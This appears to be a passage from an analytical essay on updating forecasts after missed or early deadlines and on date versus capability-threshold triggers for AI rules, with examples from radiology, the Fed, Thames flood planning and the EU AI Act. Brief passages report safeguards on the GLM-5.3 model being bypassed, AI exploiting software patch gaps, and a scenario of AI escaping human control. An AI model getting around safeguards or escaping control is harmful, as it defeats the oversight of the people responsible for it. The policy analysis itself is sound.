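| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A missed deadline is weak evidence that the event will never come when the forecaster expected it much later or was almost certain it would come. No number of missed deadlines can lower a probability that starts at 100%.

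Readers can also use the formula to hold forecasters to their answers. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050 and three quarters by 2065. Someone with these beliefs should lower the 80% to 67% if it hasn't arrived by 2050, and to 50% if it hasn't arrived by 2065.

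A forecaster might object that the miss shows only that G was too early. To allow for this, suppose that the event, if it ever happens, has a 70% chance of following a fast schedule and a 30% chance of following a slow one. It has an 80% chance of happening by the deadline on the fast schedule and a 30% chance on the slow one. As before, p is 0.9.

| Possibility | Before the deadline | After a miss |
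|---|---|---|
| The event comes, on the fast schedule | 63% | 30% |
| The event comes, on the slow schedule | 27% | 46% |
| The event never comes | 10% | 24% |

After the miss, the most likely explanation is that the forecaster used the wrong schedule, so "off on timing" is a reasonable description. Yet the chance that the event never comes has more than doubled. The chance that it will come is now 76%. It would have been 64% if the forecaster had not allowed for doubt about the schedule. That allowance counts only because the forecaster stated it before the deadline, since a slow enough schedule invented afterward could excuse any miss.

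### Forecasters who keep moving the date

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, an 80% chance of happening within ten years. Ten years pass without the event, and the forecaster repeats the same probabilities, counted from the new date. Each forecast looks sensible to someone who has not read the earlier ones. But if an event that is still to come has an 80% chance of happening in each new decade, the chance of it ever happening should have dropped from 90% to 64% after the first miss, 26% after the second and 7% after the third.

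Moving the date can be reasonable, and AI Futures Project did so openly with *AI 2027*. In the two-schedule example, the forecaster should expect a later date after the miss. But leaving p unchanged is a mistake unless other evidence offsets the miss. For instance, a prototype might start working, which is five times as likely if the event will eventually happen as if it never will. That multiplies the odds by five, from 1.8 to 1 back to 9 to 1, so the forecaster can justifiably return to 90%.

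The best protection is to write down p and G separately before the deadline. Tetlock and colleagues recommend doing this by asking whether the event will ever happen and, if so, by what dates it will be 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened. Anyone can then calculate what the forecaster should believe after any number of years without the event. The forecaster can also publish the result in advance, for example "if this hasn't happened by 2036, I will give it 64%".

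This still leaves room to argue that the test was unfair. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that people who disagree design the test together, limit in advance which excuses they will accept, and state how much each result would change their minds. If one side gives a result a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, seeing that result should shift the odds between their views by a factor of five toward the second side. Outside reviewers would keep a scorecard and fail anyone who backs out of the bet without offering a reason that others can test. A forecaster who says "it's just late" could pass by naming a milestone that should appear within two years if the event is still coming.

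No commitment can correct a starting p that was too high. A track record helps, but only in its own field. Tetlock and colleagues looked at forecasts that gave an event more than a 50% chance. On nuclear proliferation, 23% of the experts' forecasts failed, compared with 45% of the non-experts'. On border changes and secessions, 24% of the experts' forecasts failed, compared with 27% of the non-experts'. The samples were small, with only 34 forecasters in the larger round, but a proliferation expert who blamed bad timing would have deserved more patience than a non-expert who did.

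### Hinton's radiology forecast

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), said that people should stop training radiologists at once. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage objected.

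Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten in November 2026. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction, and that he had been talking only about image analysis. In a BBC interview summarised by Stellar Moments, he put his error at a factor of about two, or possibly three, which would move the five-year deadline to 2026 or 2031. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* also reports the factor of three.

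His forecast contains two claims, and the timing defence works much better for one than for the other. The first is that AI will read images better than radiologists do. The best evidence comes from a Swedish mammography trial of 105,934 women. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that with AI reading first, the screening found 29% more cancers without increasing false alarms and cut the reading workload by 44%. But the trial tested AI together with radiologists, so it doesn't show that AI alone reads images better than they do.

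AI has also moved beyond single diseases. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in September 2026, reported on what it called the world's first expert-level AI for medical images in general, which appeared in *Science*. If "expert-level" is good enough, the first claim came true just inside the ten years and nearly five years after Hinton's main date. A strict judge would leave the claim open, because matching experts is not doing better than them. Either way, Hinton has a good case that this part was only late.

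The second claim, implied by the advice to stop training, is that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expected the national supply to grow by another 26% over thirty years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage at 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners but do not interpret the images, so their shortage is evidence of strong demand for scans but does not establish how many radiologists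 hospitals need.

Better image reading would not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists, because they also carry out procedures guided by images, and doctors may order more scans if reading becomes cheaper. Hinton set no date for the second claim, but a participant in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* wrote that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. Deep learning could not completely replace radiologists by that date.

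To see how much this failure should count, suppose that in 2016 someone gave full replacement a 95% chance of ever becoming possible and, if it ever did, an 80% chance of doing so by 2021 and a 95% chance by 2026. If it hasn't by those dates, the formula lowers the chance that it ever will to 79% in 2021 and 49% in 2026. AI's progress at reading images is a reason to raise the estimate again, but staff numbers are not, because they have risen for ten years.

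Hinton also changed his claim. In 2025 he predicted that AI and a radiologist together would interpret most medical images, and that AI would make radiologists much more efficient. That is a different event from AI doing better than radiologists, so calling the original forecast right in direction hides that he partly retreated on whether that event would happen. The difference mattered to people who followed the advice. The radiologist in training who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

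### When the event comes early

An event that arrives next year completely refutes a sceptic's forecast of "not for decades", because that forecast was only about timing. The sceptic can truthfully say they never called the event impossible, but p is no longer in doubt once the event has happened. For someone planning over a shorter period, the forecast was also wrong about whether the event would happen in that period. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect AI to match the best Putnam entrants until 2051. It did so in 2025, and anyone who had used the 2051 date to plan for 2030 would have left the event out.

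People who said "never" cannot so easily claim that they were wrong only about timing. Some reinterpret "never" as "not soon", and others add a condition so that the event no longer counts, as Brooks did with driverless taxis that need occasional remote help. Evidence also cannot change a literal "never", which is a 0% chance, just as it cannot change a starting chance of 100%. In Tetlock's long-range study, 65% of the answers were zero, but forecasters had rounded many of these because the scale went up in steps of 10% and the instructions told them to round very small chances down. The study counted each zero as 1% when calculating log scores, but left the zeros unchanged for its main measure, the Brier score.

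Sceptics tend to have good records until the event happens. In 1997 proliferation experts gave an 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, while non-experts gave 18%. No such attack happened, and the experts had the better (lower) Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. A long run of correct "not yet" answers is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster would have done if the event had come early.

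People may make "not for decades" errors partly because they underestimate how chances accumulate. A steady 10% chance in every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years gave lower chances for the longer periods than this calculation implies.

An early arrival should also change how much we trust the same forecaster's other dates. Suppose a sceptic spreads the chance of each of several events evenly over 40 years, and we think there is a 20% chance that the true pace is four times as fast, which would spread them over ten years. One event then arrives within five years. This had a 12.5% chance on the sceptic's schedule and a 50% chance on the fast one, so our probability for the fast schedule should rise from 20% to 50%. If a second event also arrives within the five years, that probability should rise to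 80%, but if it doesn't, the probability should fall to 36%. We therefore have to check all the sceptic's dates, not just those for events that came early.

This reasoning applies only to events that depend on the same kind of progress. In Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey, eight tasks were achieved before the experts' 90% range began. That is a strong reason to bring forward the same experts' other dates for language and programming, but a much weaker reason to expect a robot that folds laundry, which was already behind schedule in the 2016 survey.

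## When a calendar date beats a capability threshold, and when it does not

A government that expects a dangerous technology has to decide when its rules should start. It can use a *calendar trigger*, which starts a rule on a date fixed in advance, or a *capability threshold*, which starts it once tests show the technology has reached a certain level. A calendar trigger relies on a forecast of both whether and when the capability will arrive. A threshold needs neither forecast, but the rule may start late because people need time to notice the capability and act.

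### The best calendar date

Suppose a rule is useful only once AI has some dangerous capability. Let a be the burden, such as paperwork and delayed products, of each year the rule is in force before the capability arrives, and let b be the harm from each year the capability exists without the rule.

Let F(d) be the probability that the capability has arrived by date d. Starting the rule one day later saves a day's worth of a if the capability has not arrived by then, which has probability 1 − F(d). It adds a day's worth of b if the capability has arrived, which has probability F(d). Waiting is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F(d)) is greater than bF(d), so on the best date the two are equal. Solving for F(d) gives

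F(d) = a/(a + b)

Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem* because a newspaper seller can use the same calculation to decide how many copies to order when unsold copies and missed sales have different costs.

If a year with the capability but without the rule does nine times as much harm as a year of unnecessary regulation (b = 9a), the best start date for the rule is when the capability has a 10% chance of having arrived. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from year 2 to year 12, that date is year 3. A rule starting then has a 90% chance of being too early, by 4.5 years on average, which adds 4.05a to the expected harm. It has a 10% chance of being too late, by half a year on average, which adds 0.45a. The total is 4.5a, compared with 12.5a for a rule starting at the median date, year 7.

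The best date therefore depends on the early end of the forecast, which AI experts have sometimes got badly wrong. A rule that used the 2016 survey's 10% date for AI matching the best Putnam entrants would start six years late and incur a loss of 54a. Rules based on the 2022 survey's 10% dates would have been late for all eight tasks that AI achieved before the experts' 90% range began.

### What a threshold rule costs

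A threshold rule relies on an indicator, such as a test score. How late the rule starts depends on three periods:

lateness = detection time + preparation time − warning

Detection time is how long people take to notice that the indicator has crossed the threshold. Preparation time is how long they then need to put the rule into effect. The warning is the time between the indicator crossing the threshold and the dangerous capability arriving. If detection takes three months, preparation takes twelve and the warning is nine, the rule takes effect six months after the capability arrives.

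In the example, starting six months late produces a loss of 4.5a, the same as the best calendar date. A threshold rule that starts a year late produces twice that loss, 9a. If the indicator gave 18 months of warning instead of nine, the rule would start three months early and the loss would be only 0.25a.

The break-even point depends on how uncertain the arrival date is. If arrival is equally likely at any time in a window of w years, the best date and the threshold cost the same when the threshold rule is late by

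(a/(a + b)) × w/2

With b = 9a, this is half a year for a ten-year window but only about five weeks for a two-year window, so a date is the better choice when the timing forecast is good.

The break-even point also depends on how burdensome the rule is. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that strong interventions are very burdensome, citing nuclear non-proliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. If the rule's yearly burden equals the harm it prevents (b = a), the best date in the example moves to year 7, and a threshold is at least as good as the date if it is no more than 2.5 years late. If the harm is 99 times the burden, a threshold loses its advantage once it is more than 18 days late. A light rule, such as a duty to report test results, is therefore a better candidate for a fixed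 date than a burdensome one, such as a ban.

These figures assume that harm builds up steadily, but some harm is irreversible. For example, anyone can download and run the parameters of an *open-weight* model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who releases such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor its users or withdraw it. Suppose that any lateness, even one day, causes a loss of 20a. The best date is then year 2, just before the capability could arrive, with an expected loss of 5a. A threshold rule that is always slightly late has a loss of 20a.

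### When the capability may never arrive

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the capability doesn't arrive within 20 years, and that otherwise it arrives between years 2 and 12 as before. If it doesn't arrive, a rule that starts in year 3 imposes 17 years of unnecessary cost, so the expected cost of the year-3 date rises to 0.7 × 4.5a + 0.3 × 17a, or 8.25a. The threshold rule that is six months late costs nothing in that case, so its expected cost falls to 0.7 × 4.5a, or 3.15a.

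Choosing a better date hardly helps, because starting on any early date keeps the rule in force for many years in the cases where nothing happens. The capability now has a 10% chance of arriving by about year 3.4, and starting the rule then results in a loss of 8.19a.

Even the threshold rule that is a year late now costs 6.3a, which is less than the date costs. This rule would cost about the same as the best date if the chance of no arrival were 21%. Doubt about whether the capability will arrive therefore favours thresholds, while slow detection and long preparation favour dates. The comparison leaves out the cost of testing and assumes tests never raise false alarms.

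### The case for if-then commitments

Policy researchers call threshold rules for AI *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives their general form in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards are strong protection against theft of the model and against users who try to obtain such advice. Karnofsky (2024) then discussed which capabilities could serve as tripwires.

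He argues mainly that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it may never come will expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

The model supports this argument. Suppose one person is sure that the capability will arrive between years 2 and 12, while a sceptic gives that a 5% chance and otherwise expects it not to arrive within 20 years. They can't agree on a date, because the first person wants year 3 and the sceptic, whose probability of arrival never reaches 10%, wants no date at all. But a threshold rule that is six months late results in a loss of 4.5a by the first person's estimate, which is no more than the loss from the best date. By the sceptic's estimate, the loss is about 0.2a, compared with 5.9a with no rule.

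Forecasts remain useful for planning. Karnofsky suggests that a company can use its estimate of when the capability will arrive to decide when to hire security staff and develop safeguards. If the forecast is wrong, the company will have prepared too early or too late, but its obligation still depends on the capability.

### Problems with measuring a capability

A dangerous capability can be hard to measure. The ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire would give novices access to the model and see whether they could make a weapon more often than a control group without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes, which are still slow and expensive. Karnofsky imagines a malicious user working for about six months. A study that gave its participants the same time would take half a year, and with a delay that long, the threshold does only as well as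 the best calendar date.

When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, most testers therefore used quick tests, such as questions about biology, which are easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails them is probably far from the capability threshold, but one that passes has not necessarily crossed it.

Thresholds, like predictions, can also be worded vaguely. Karnofsky's tripwire refers to a "substantial chance" of success, which he suggests should mean more than 10%, but he does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Cotra's two AI graders disagreed about whether AI had organised a birthday party, and a company with a product at stake would have more reason to dispute the result.

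Tests can also understate a capability, because a model that fails may succeed with different instructions, further training or better tools. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested on hacking tasks, and expects that its results slightly understate what they can do. Karnofsky recommends giving experienced researchers enough time to draw out a model's full ability, but accepts that they will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Tests can overstate a capability if a model has memorised the answers, but when b = 9a, a month of missed danger counts as much as nine months of false alarm.

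A company may also control the tests of its own model. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it has to pay for safeguards or delay a product, so it has a reason to choose an easy test or interpret the result generously. When Karnofsky wrote, the commitments were voluntary and had little outside oversight. He thought their long-run success would probably depend on independent auditors and regulation.

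Outside testers can sometimes assess a model before its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint work by British and American government institutes on a Chinese model. They published it on 23 July, about a week before the developer planned to release the model's weights. But publishing an assessment does not stop a company from releasing its model.

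Harm may also come before the threshold is reached. In the discussion of *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which proposes a treaty based on if-then commitments, one objector asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. Karnofsky's answer is to leave a buffer by making safeguards mandatory when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

The formula for the best date also gives the right size for the buffer. Suppose the dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from one to three years after a model passes an early-warning test. If b = 9a, the rule should take effect 1.2 years after the model passes, when there is a 10% chance that the capability has arrived. The three months of detection and twelve of preparation in the earlier example total 1.25 years, which is very close, and the expected loss is only 0.9a. The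 buffer works well because the time between the indicator and the capability varies by only two years, while the arrival date varies by ten. But if a model passes the test and the dangerous capability never follows, the rule causes the same loss as a mistaken calendar date.

A buffer doesn't help with harm that no one thought to test for. Karnofsky also thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents, which may have no clear threshold and may be better handled as problems appear.

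Even a clear threshold may not make anyone act. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI showed signs of deception. It argues that AI has now met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause. This suggests that people get used to a capability as it approaches and stop treating it as a reason to act, much as they move the milestone in a prediction. It does not show that companies break such promises, because nobody made these. A written threshold with an outside judge is harder to move or ignore.

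### Preparing early and adding a backstop

Much of the delay in a threshold rule can come from preparation, some of which can start now. Suppose the rule would start a year late, at a cost of 9a. The government could do nine months of the preparation now, such as drafting the rule and training inspectors, and then stay ready for a tenth of the rule's annual cost. The rule would then start only three months late, which costs 2.25a. Staying ready until then would add 0.7a on average, bringing the total to about 3a. If there is a 30% chance that the capability does not arrive, the expected total is 2.7a, compared with 6.3a without early preparation.

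A *backstop date* protects against a different failure by putting the rule into force on a set date even if nobody has observed the capability. Suppose again that the capability is certain to arrive and that the threshold rule is six months late. Adding a backstop at year 7.5 reduces the expected loss from 4.5a to 3.4a, so the combination is better than either a date or a threshold. If the capability has not arrived by year 7.5, its chance of arriving in the next year is about 22%, and this chance rises in later years. Multiplying 22% by the 4.5a loss from a late start gives about a, the loss from having the rule in force for a year. Before year 7.5, waiting for the threshold has a lower expected loss.

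A backstop is most valuable when tests may fail. In the last column of the table, the tests have a 10% chance of missing the capability completely, in which case a threshold alone would not start the rule within the 20 years.

| Rule | Arrival certain | 30% chance of no arrival | 30% chance of no arrival, and tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in year 3 | 4.5a | 8.25a | 8.25a |
| Threshold, six months late | 4.5a | 3.15a | 11.0a |
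| The same threshold with a backstop at year 7.5 | 3.4a | 6.1a | 6.9a |

If the tests always work but the capability may never arrive, adding the backstop nearly doubles the cost of the threshold rule. If the tests may miss the capability, the threshold with a backstop is the best of the three rules. The threshold alone is worse than the year-3 date if the chance of a miss is above about 6.5%. Whether to add a backstop depends mainly on how much the government trusts the tests and how likely it thinks the capability is to arrive at all.

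### A date counted from a threshold

A rule can also start a fixed time after models reach a capability threshold. This suits dangers that come from many people having a capability, because a few companies usually have it first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by strengthening power grid security or stockpiling protective equipment.

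Toner argues that companies spend more and more to train the best model, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needed one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping a capability away from everyone would therefore require more and more intrusive controls, which would work less and less well. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend that society also reduce the harm a capability causes once it has spread.

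In the lateness formula, the buffer takes the place of the warning. Its length can be estimated from how far open-weight models are behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The latest general measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

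For Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, the buffer lasted 64 days, not 93, because its developer released the weights on 4 November. Anyone could download the model during the other 29 days. The buffer for the current best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, has not ended, so only its minimum length is known. Companies may also reach a score privately before they release a model, which gives them more time to prepare but helps others only if the companies announce the score.

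The lag is longer for hacking, the capability that has caused most concern. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks that test particular skills, and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. These estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

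General measurements give shorter lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. But the lag on a single test can be very different. One participant in the discussion of *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* puts an open-weight model about ten months behind on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. A government should therefore use the lag for the capability it is worried about, and also consider what hardware people would need. Epoch AI lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models within a year.

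If a government needs one month to detect a new hacking capability and twelve to prepare, a buffer of six to seven months leaves the rule six to seven months late. With the 64-day buffer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the rule would be almost eleven months late.

If preparation is already complete, a fixed countdown can work very well, because a forecast of the lag can be off by only a couple of months, while a forecast of the capability itself can be off by years. Raschka gives lags at release of 64, 71, 95 and 130 days for four flagship open-weight models. (Ergo was 175 days behind at release, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed its score, so Ergo did not end a buffer.) A countdown set to the 90-day average would have been too long for two of the four. If future lags are spread evenly between 64 and 130 days and b = 9a, the best countdown is about 71 days, with an expected loss of less than 0.1a.

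A buffer against AI hacking ended in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated attacks on software on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities, and simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its limited release as a success, but the number of vulnerabilities found suggests that the delay gave defenders useful time.

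Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep such capabilities from malicious users. AISI's results suggest that this claim was a little early, because the best open-weight model at the time matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. Uren was right that restricting access could not work for long, but a delay of a few months can still matter if defenders use it.

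Preparation time has to include getting a repair to users as well as finding the vulnerability. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox repairs to work out attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. After a wave of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that security teams were under strain. He took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair software, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

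To lengthen a buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the release of open-weight models with dangerous capabilities, and that researchers get better at predicting those capabilities so that preparation can start before the first model has them. Neither guarantees enough time, because a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

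Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. If the danger is that an advanced AI system escapes human control, the escape could begin with the first model capable of it, inside the company that built it. The time open-weight models take to catch up then gives no warning, so a rule has to start on a calendar date or rely on an indicator that appears before models become dangerous.

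## Date triggers and threshold triggers in practice

The cost model assumes that a government chooses a trigger once and keeps it. In practice, rule-makers can revise a trigger, so it also matters who measures the condition and who can change it when a forecast turns out wrong.

### The Federal Reserve's dates and thresholds

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tried both kinds of trigger within two years. It had cut its main interest rate almost to zero in 2008 and wanted borrowers to believe that the rate would stay low. In August 2011 it said the rate was unlikely to change until at least mid-2013. It later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*.

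These were "no earlier than" dates, like most of Brooks's. The Fed did not raise the rate until December 2015, so all three statements were literally correct. But a borrower who took mid-2013 as the Fed's best guess would have been two and a half years too early. Borrowers also couldn't easily tell whether the date had moved because the Fed expected a weaker economy or because it had decided to keep rates low for longer with the same economic outlook.

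In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with thresholds. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as three conditions held:

- Unemployment was above 6.5%.
- Forecast inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%.
- People's expectations of inflation in the longer term were stable.

Fed chairman Ben Bernanke explained that replacing the date with a threshold did not alter the expected timing, because the Fed forecast that unemployment would reach the threshold in 2015, the same year as the old date. The advantage of the threshold was that investors could revise the expected date themselves whenever new unemployment figures came out.

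The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a separate agency, measures unemployment, so the Fed could not adjust the figure. The inflation condition was less independent because it relied on a forecast. The Fed also reserved the right to consider other information, and it never promised to raise the rate as soon as unemployment reached 6.5%.

Unemployment fell faster than the Fed had forecast. It was 6.7% in February 2014, and in March the Fed dropped the 6.5% threshold and said it would look at a wide range of information instead. In April unemployment fell to 6.3%, at least eight months before the Fed had expected it to fall below 6.5%. The Fed raised interest rates 20 months later, when unemployment was about 5%.

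The threshold failed because unemployment had become a poor guide to the strength of the economy. Some of the fall came from people who had stopped looking for work, which lowers the rate without giving anyone a job, and inflation was still below the Fed's target. The abandoned date of mid-2015 was only about six months early. This is weak evidence for dates in general, because the Fed's first date missed by much more, and the Fed decided when to raise the rate, so it could have made any of its dates come true.

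### A flood plan that follows the sea

In 2012, England's Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. According to *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The sea will almost certainly keep rising, but nobody knows how fast, so nearly all the uncertainty is about when the city will need higher defences.

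The agency therefore monitors ten indicators. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a summary of its five-year review, explains that sea level helps to show when to raise the existing defences and when to build major new ones, such as a replacement for the Thames Barrier, the movable gates across the river. Another indicator is how often the Barrier closes, and one threshold is an average of 50 closures a year. The Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because of heavy river flow, but far less often in most other years. Using an average prevents one wet winter from triggering a major building project, but it also slows detection.

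New defences take decades to plan and build, so the agency must decide on them before the sea reaches the dangerous level. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* describes how planners set the date for that decision. They choose the sea level at which the new defence must be ready, estimate from recorded levels when the sea will reach it, and subtract the time needed to plan and build the defence.

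Suppose the new defence takes 30 years to plan and build and must be ready by the time the sea has risen another 400 mm.

| Speed of sea level rise | Sea reaches the threshold | Decision needed | Rise by the time of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | In 80 years | In 50 years | 250 mm |
| 8 mm a year | In 50 years | In 20 years | 160 mm |

The faster rise brings both the threshold and the decision forward by 30 years. That is a little over a third of the original wait for the threshold, but three-fifths of the original wait for the decision. A long lead time therefore makes an error about speed more serious. It also means that planners still have to predict the sea level 30 years ahead when they decide, although this is easier than predicting it 80 years ahead.

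If an indicator differs significantly from the plan's assumptions, the agency has to review the plan. The review may change only the timing, or it may lead to a different kind of defence. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* also recommends keeping each step adaptable, to avoid work that turns out to be unnecessary.

The ten-year review found that sea level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the report on the review, projects that sea levels that now occur once a century will occur every year by 2100. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. But it also cut its forecast of how much tidal habitat the estuary will lose by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100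 from 2012 to 2023*.

The deadline moved by 15 years, but the agency kept its method for setting deadlines. Sea level suits this method unusually well because it changes slowly, a gauge can measure it directly, and the people who pay for the defences cannot influence the reading. AI capabilities change quickly and cannot be measured directly, and the people who would pay for safeguards can influence the results.

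### The EU's dates for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties, such as managing risks and ensuring human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. They were due a year later for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, which other safety laws already regulate.

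These dates were forecasts of when preparations would be finished, not of AI progress. Companies were supposed to have *harmonised standards*, technical documents that give a company a legal presumption of compliance if it follows them. Each country also had to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. The standards and the appointments were both late. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up work on the standards. They would skip the final vote on a standard if the preceding consultation had a positive result, and deal with any comments in the next version.

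On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the dates with a condition. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools for compliance were available. Each group also had a latest date in case the confirmation never came, so the proposal was in effect a threshold with a backstop date. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, removed the condition and kept the latest dates.

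| Systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

People can observe whether standards are ready, but this shows whether companies and regulators are prepared, not how capable or dangerous AI has become. The Commission's condition would not have brought the duties forward even if AI systems had suddenly started to do much more harm. It could even have rewarded slow work on the standards, because companies help to write them and some would gain from a later start, though the latest permitted start dates limited that incentive.

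### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

On 13 March 2026, the Council favoured fixed dates (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Five days later, two parliamentary committees also backed them, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Their report, the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), proposed a set timeline "to ensure legal certainty and predictability". The press release on the vote, the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, gives the same reason.

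Under the Commission's proposal, a company would have learned its deadline only six or twelve months in advance. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a "moving target", because the Commission could also decide to start that period early. The Commission would have judged readiness itself and could have counted its own guidelines as well as the standards.

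Business groups disagreed about whether an unknown date was worse than a known date without standards. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a technology association, wanted fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to depend on standards and guidance because its members rely on them to comply. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. Consumer and civil society groups opposed both kinds of delay.

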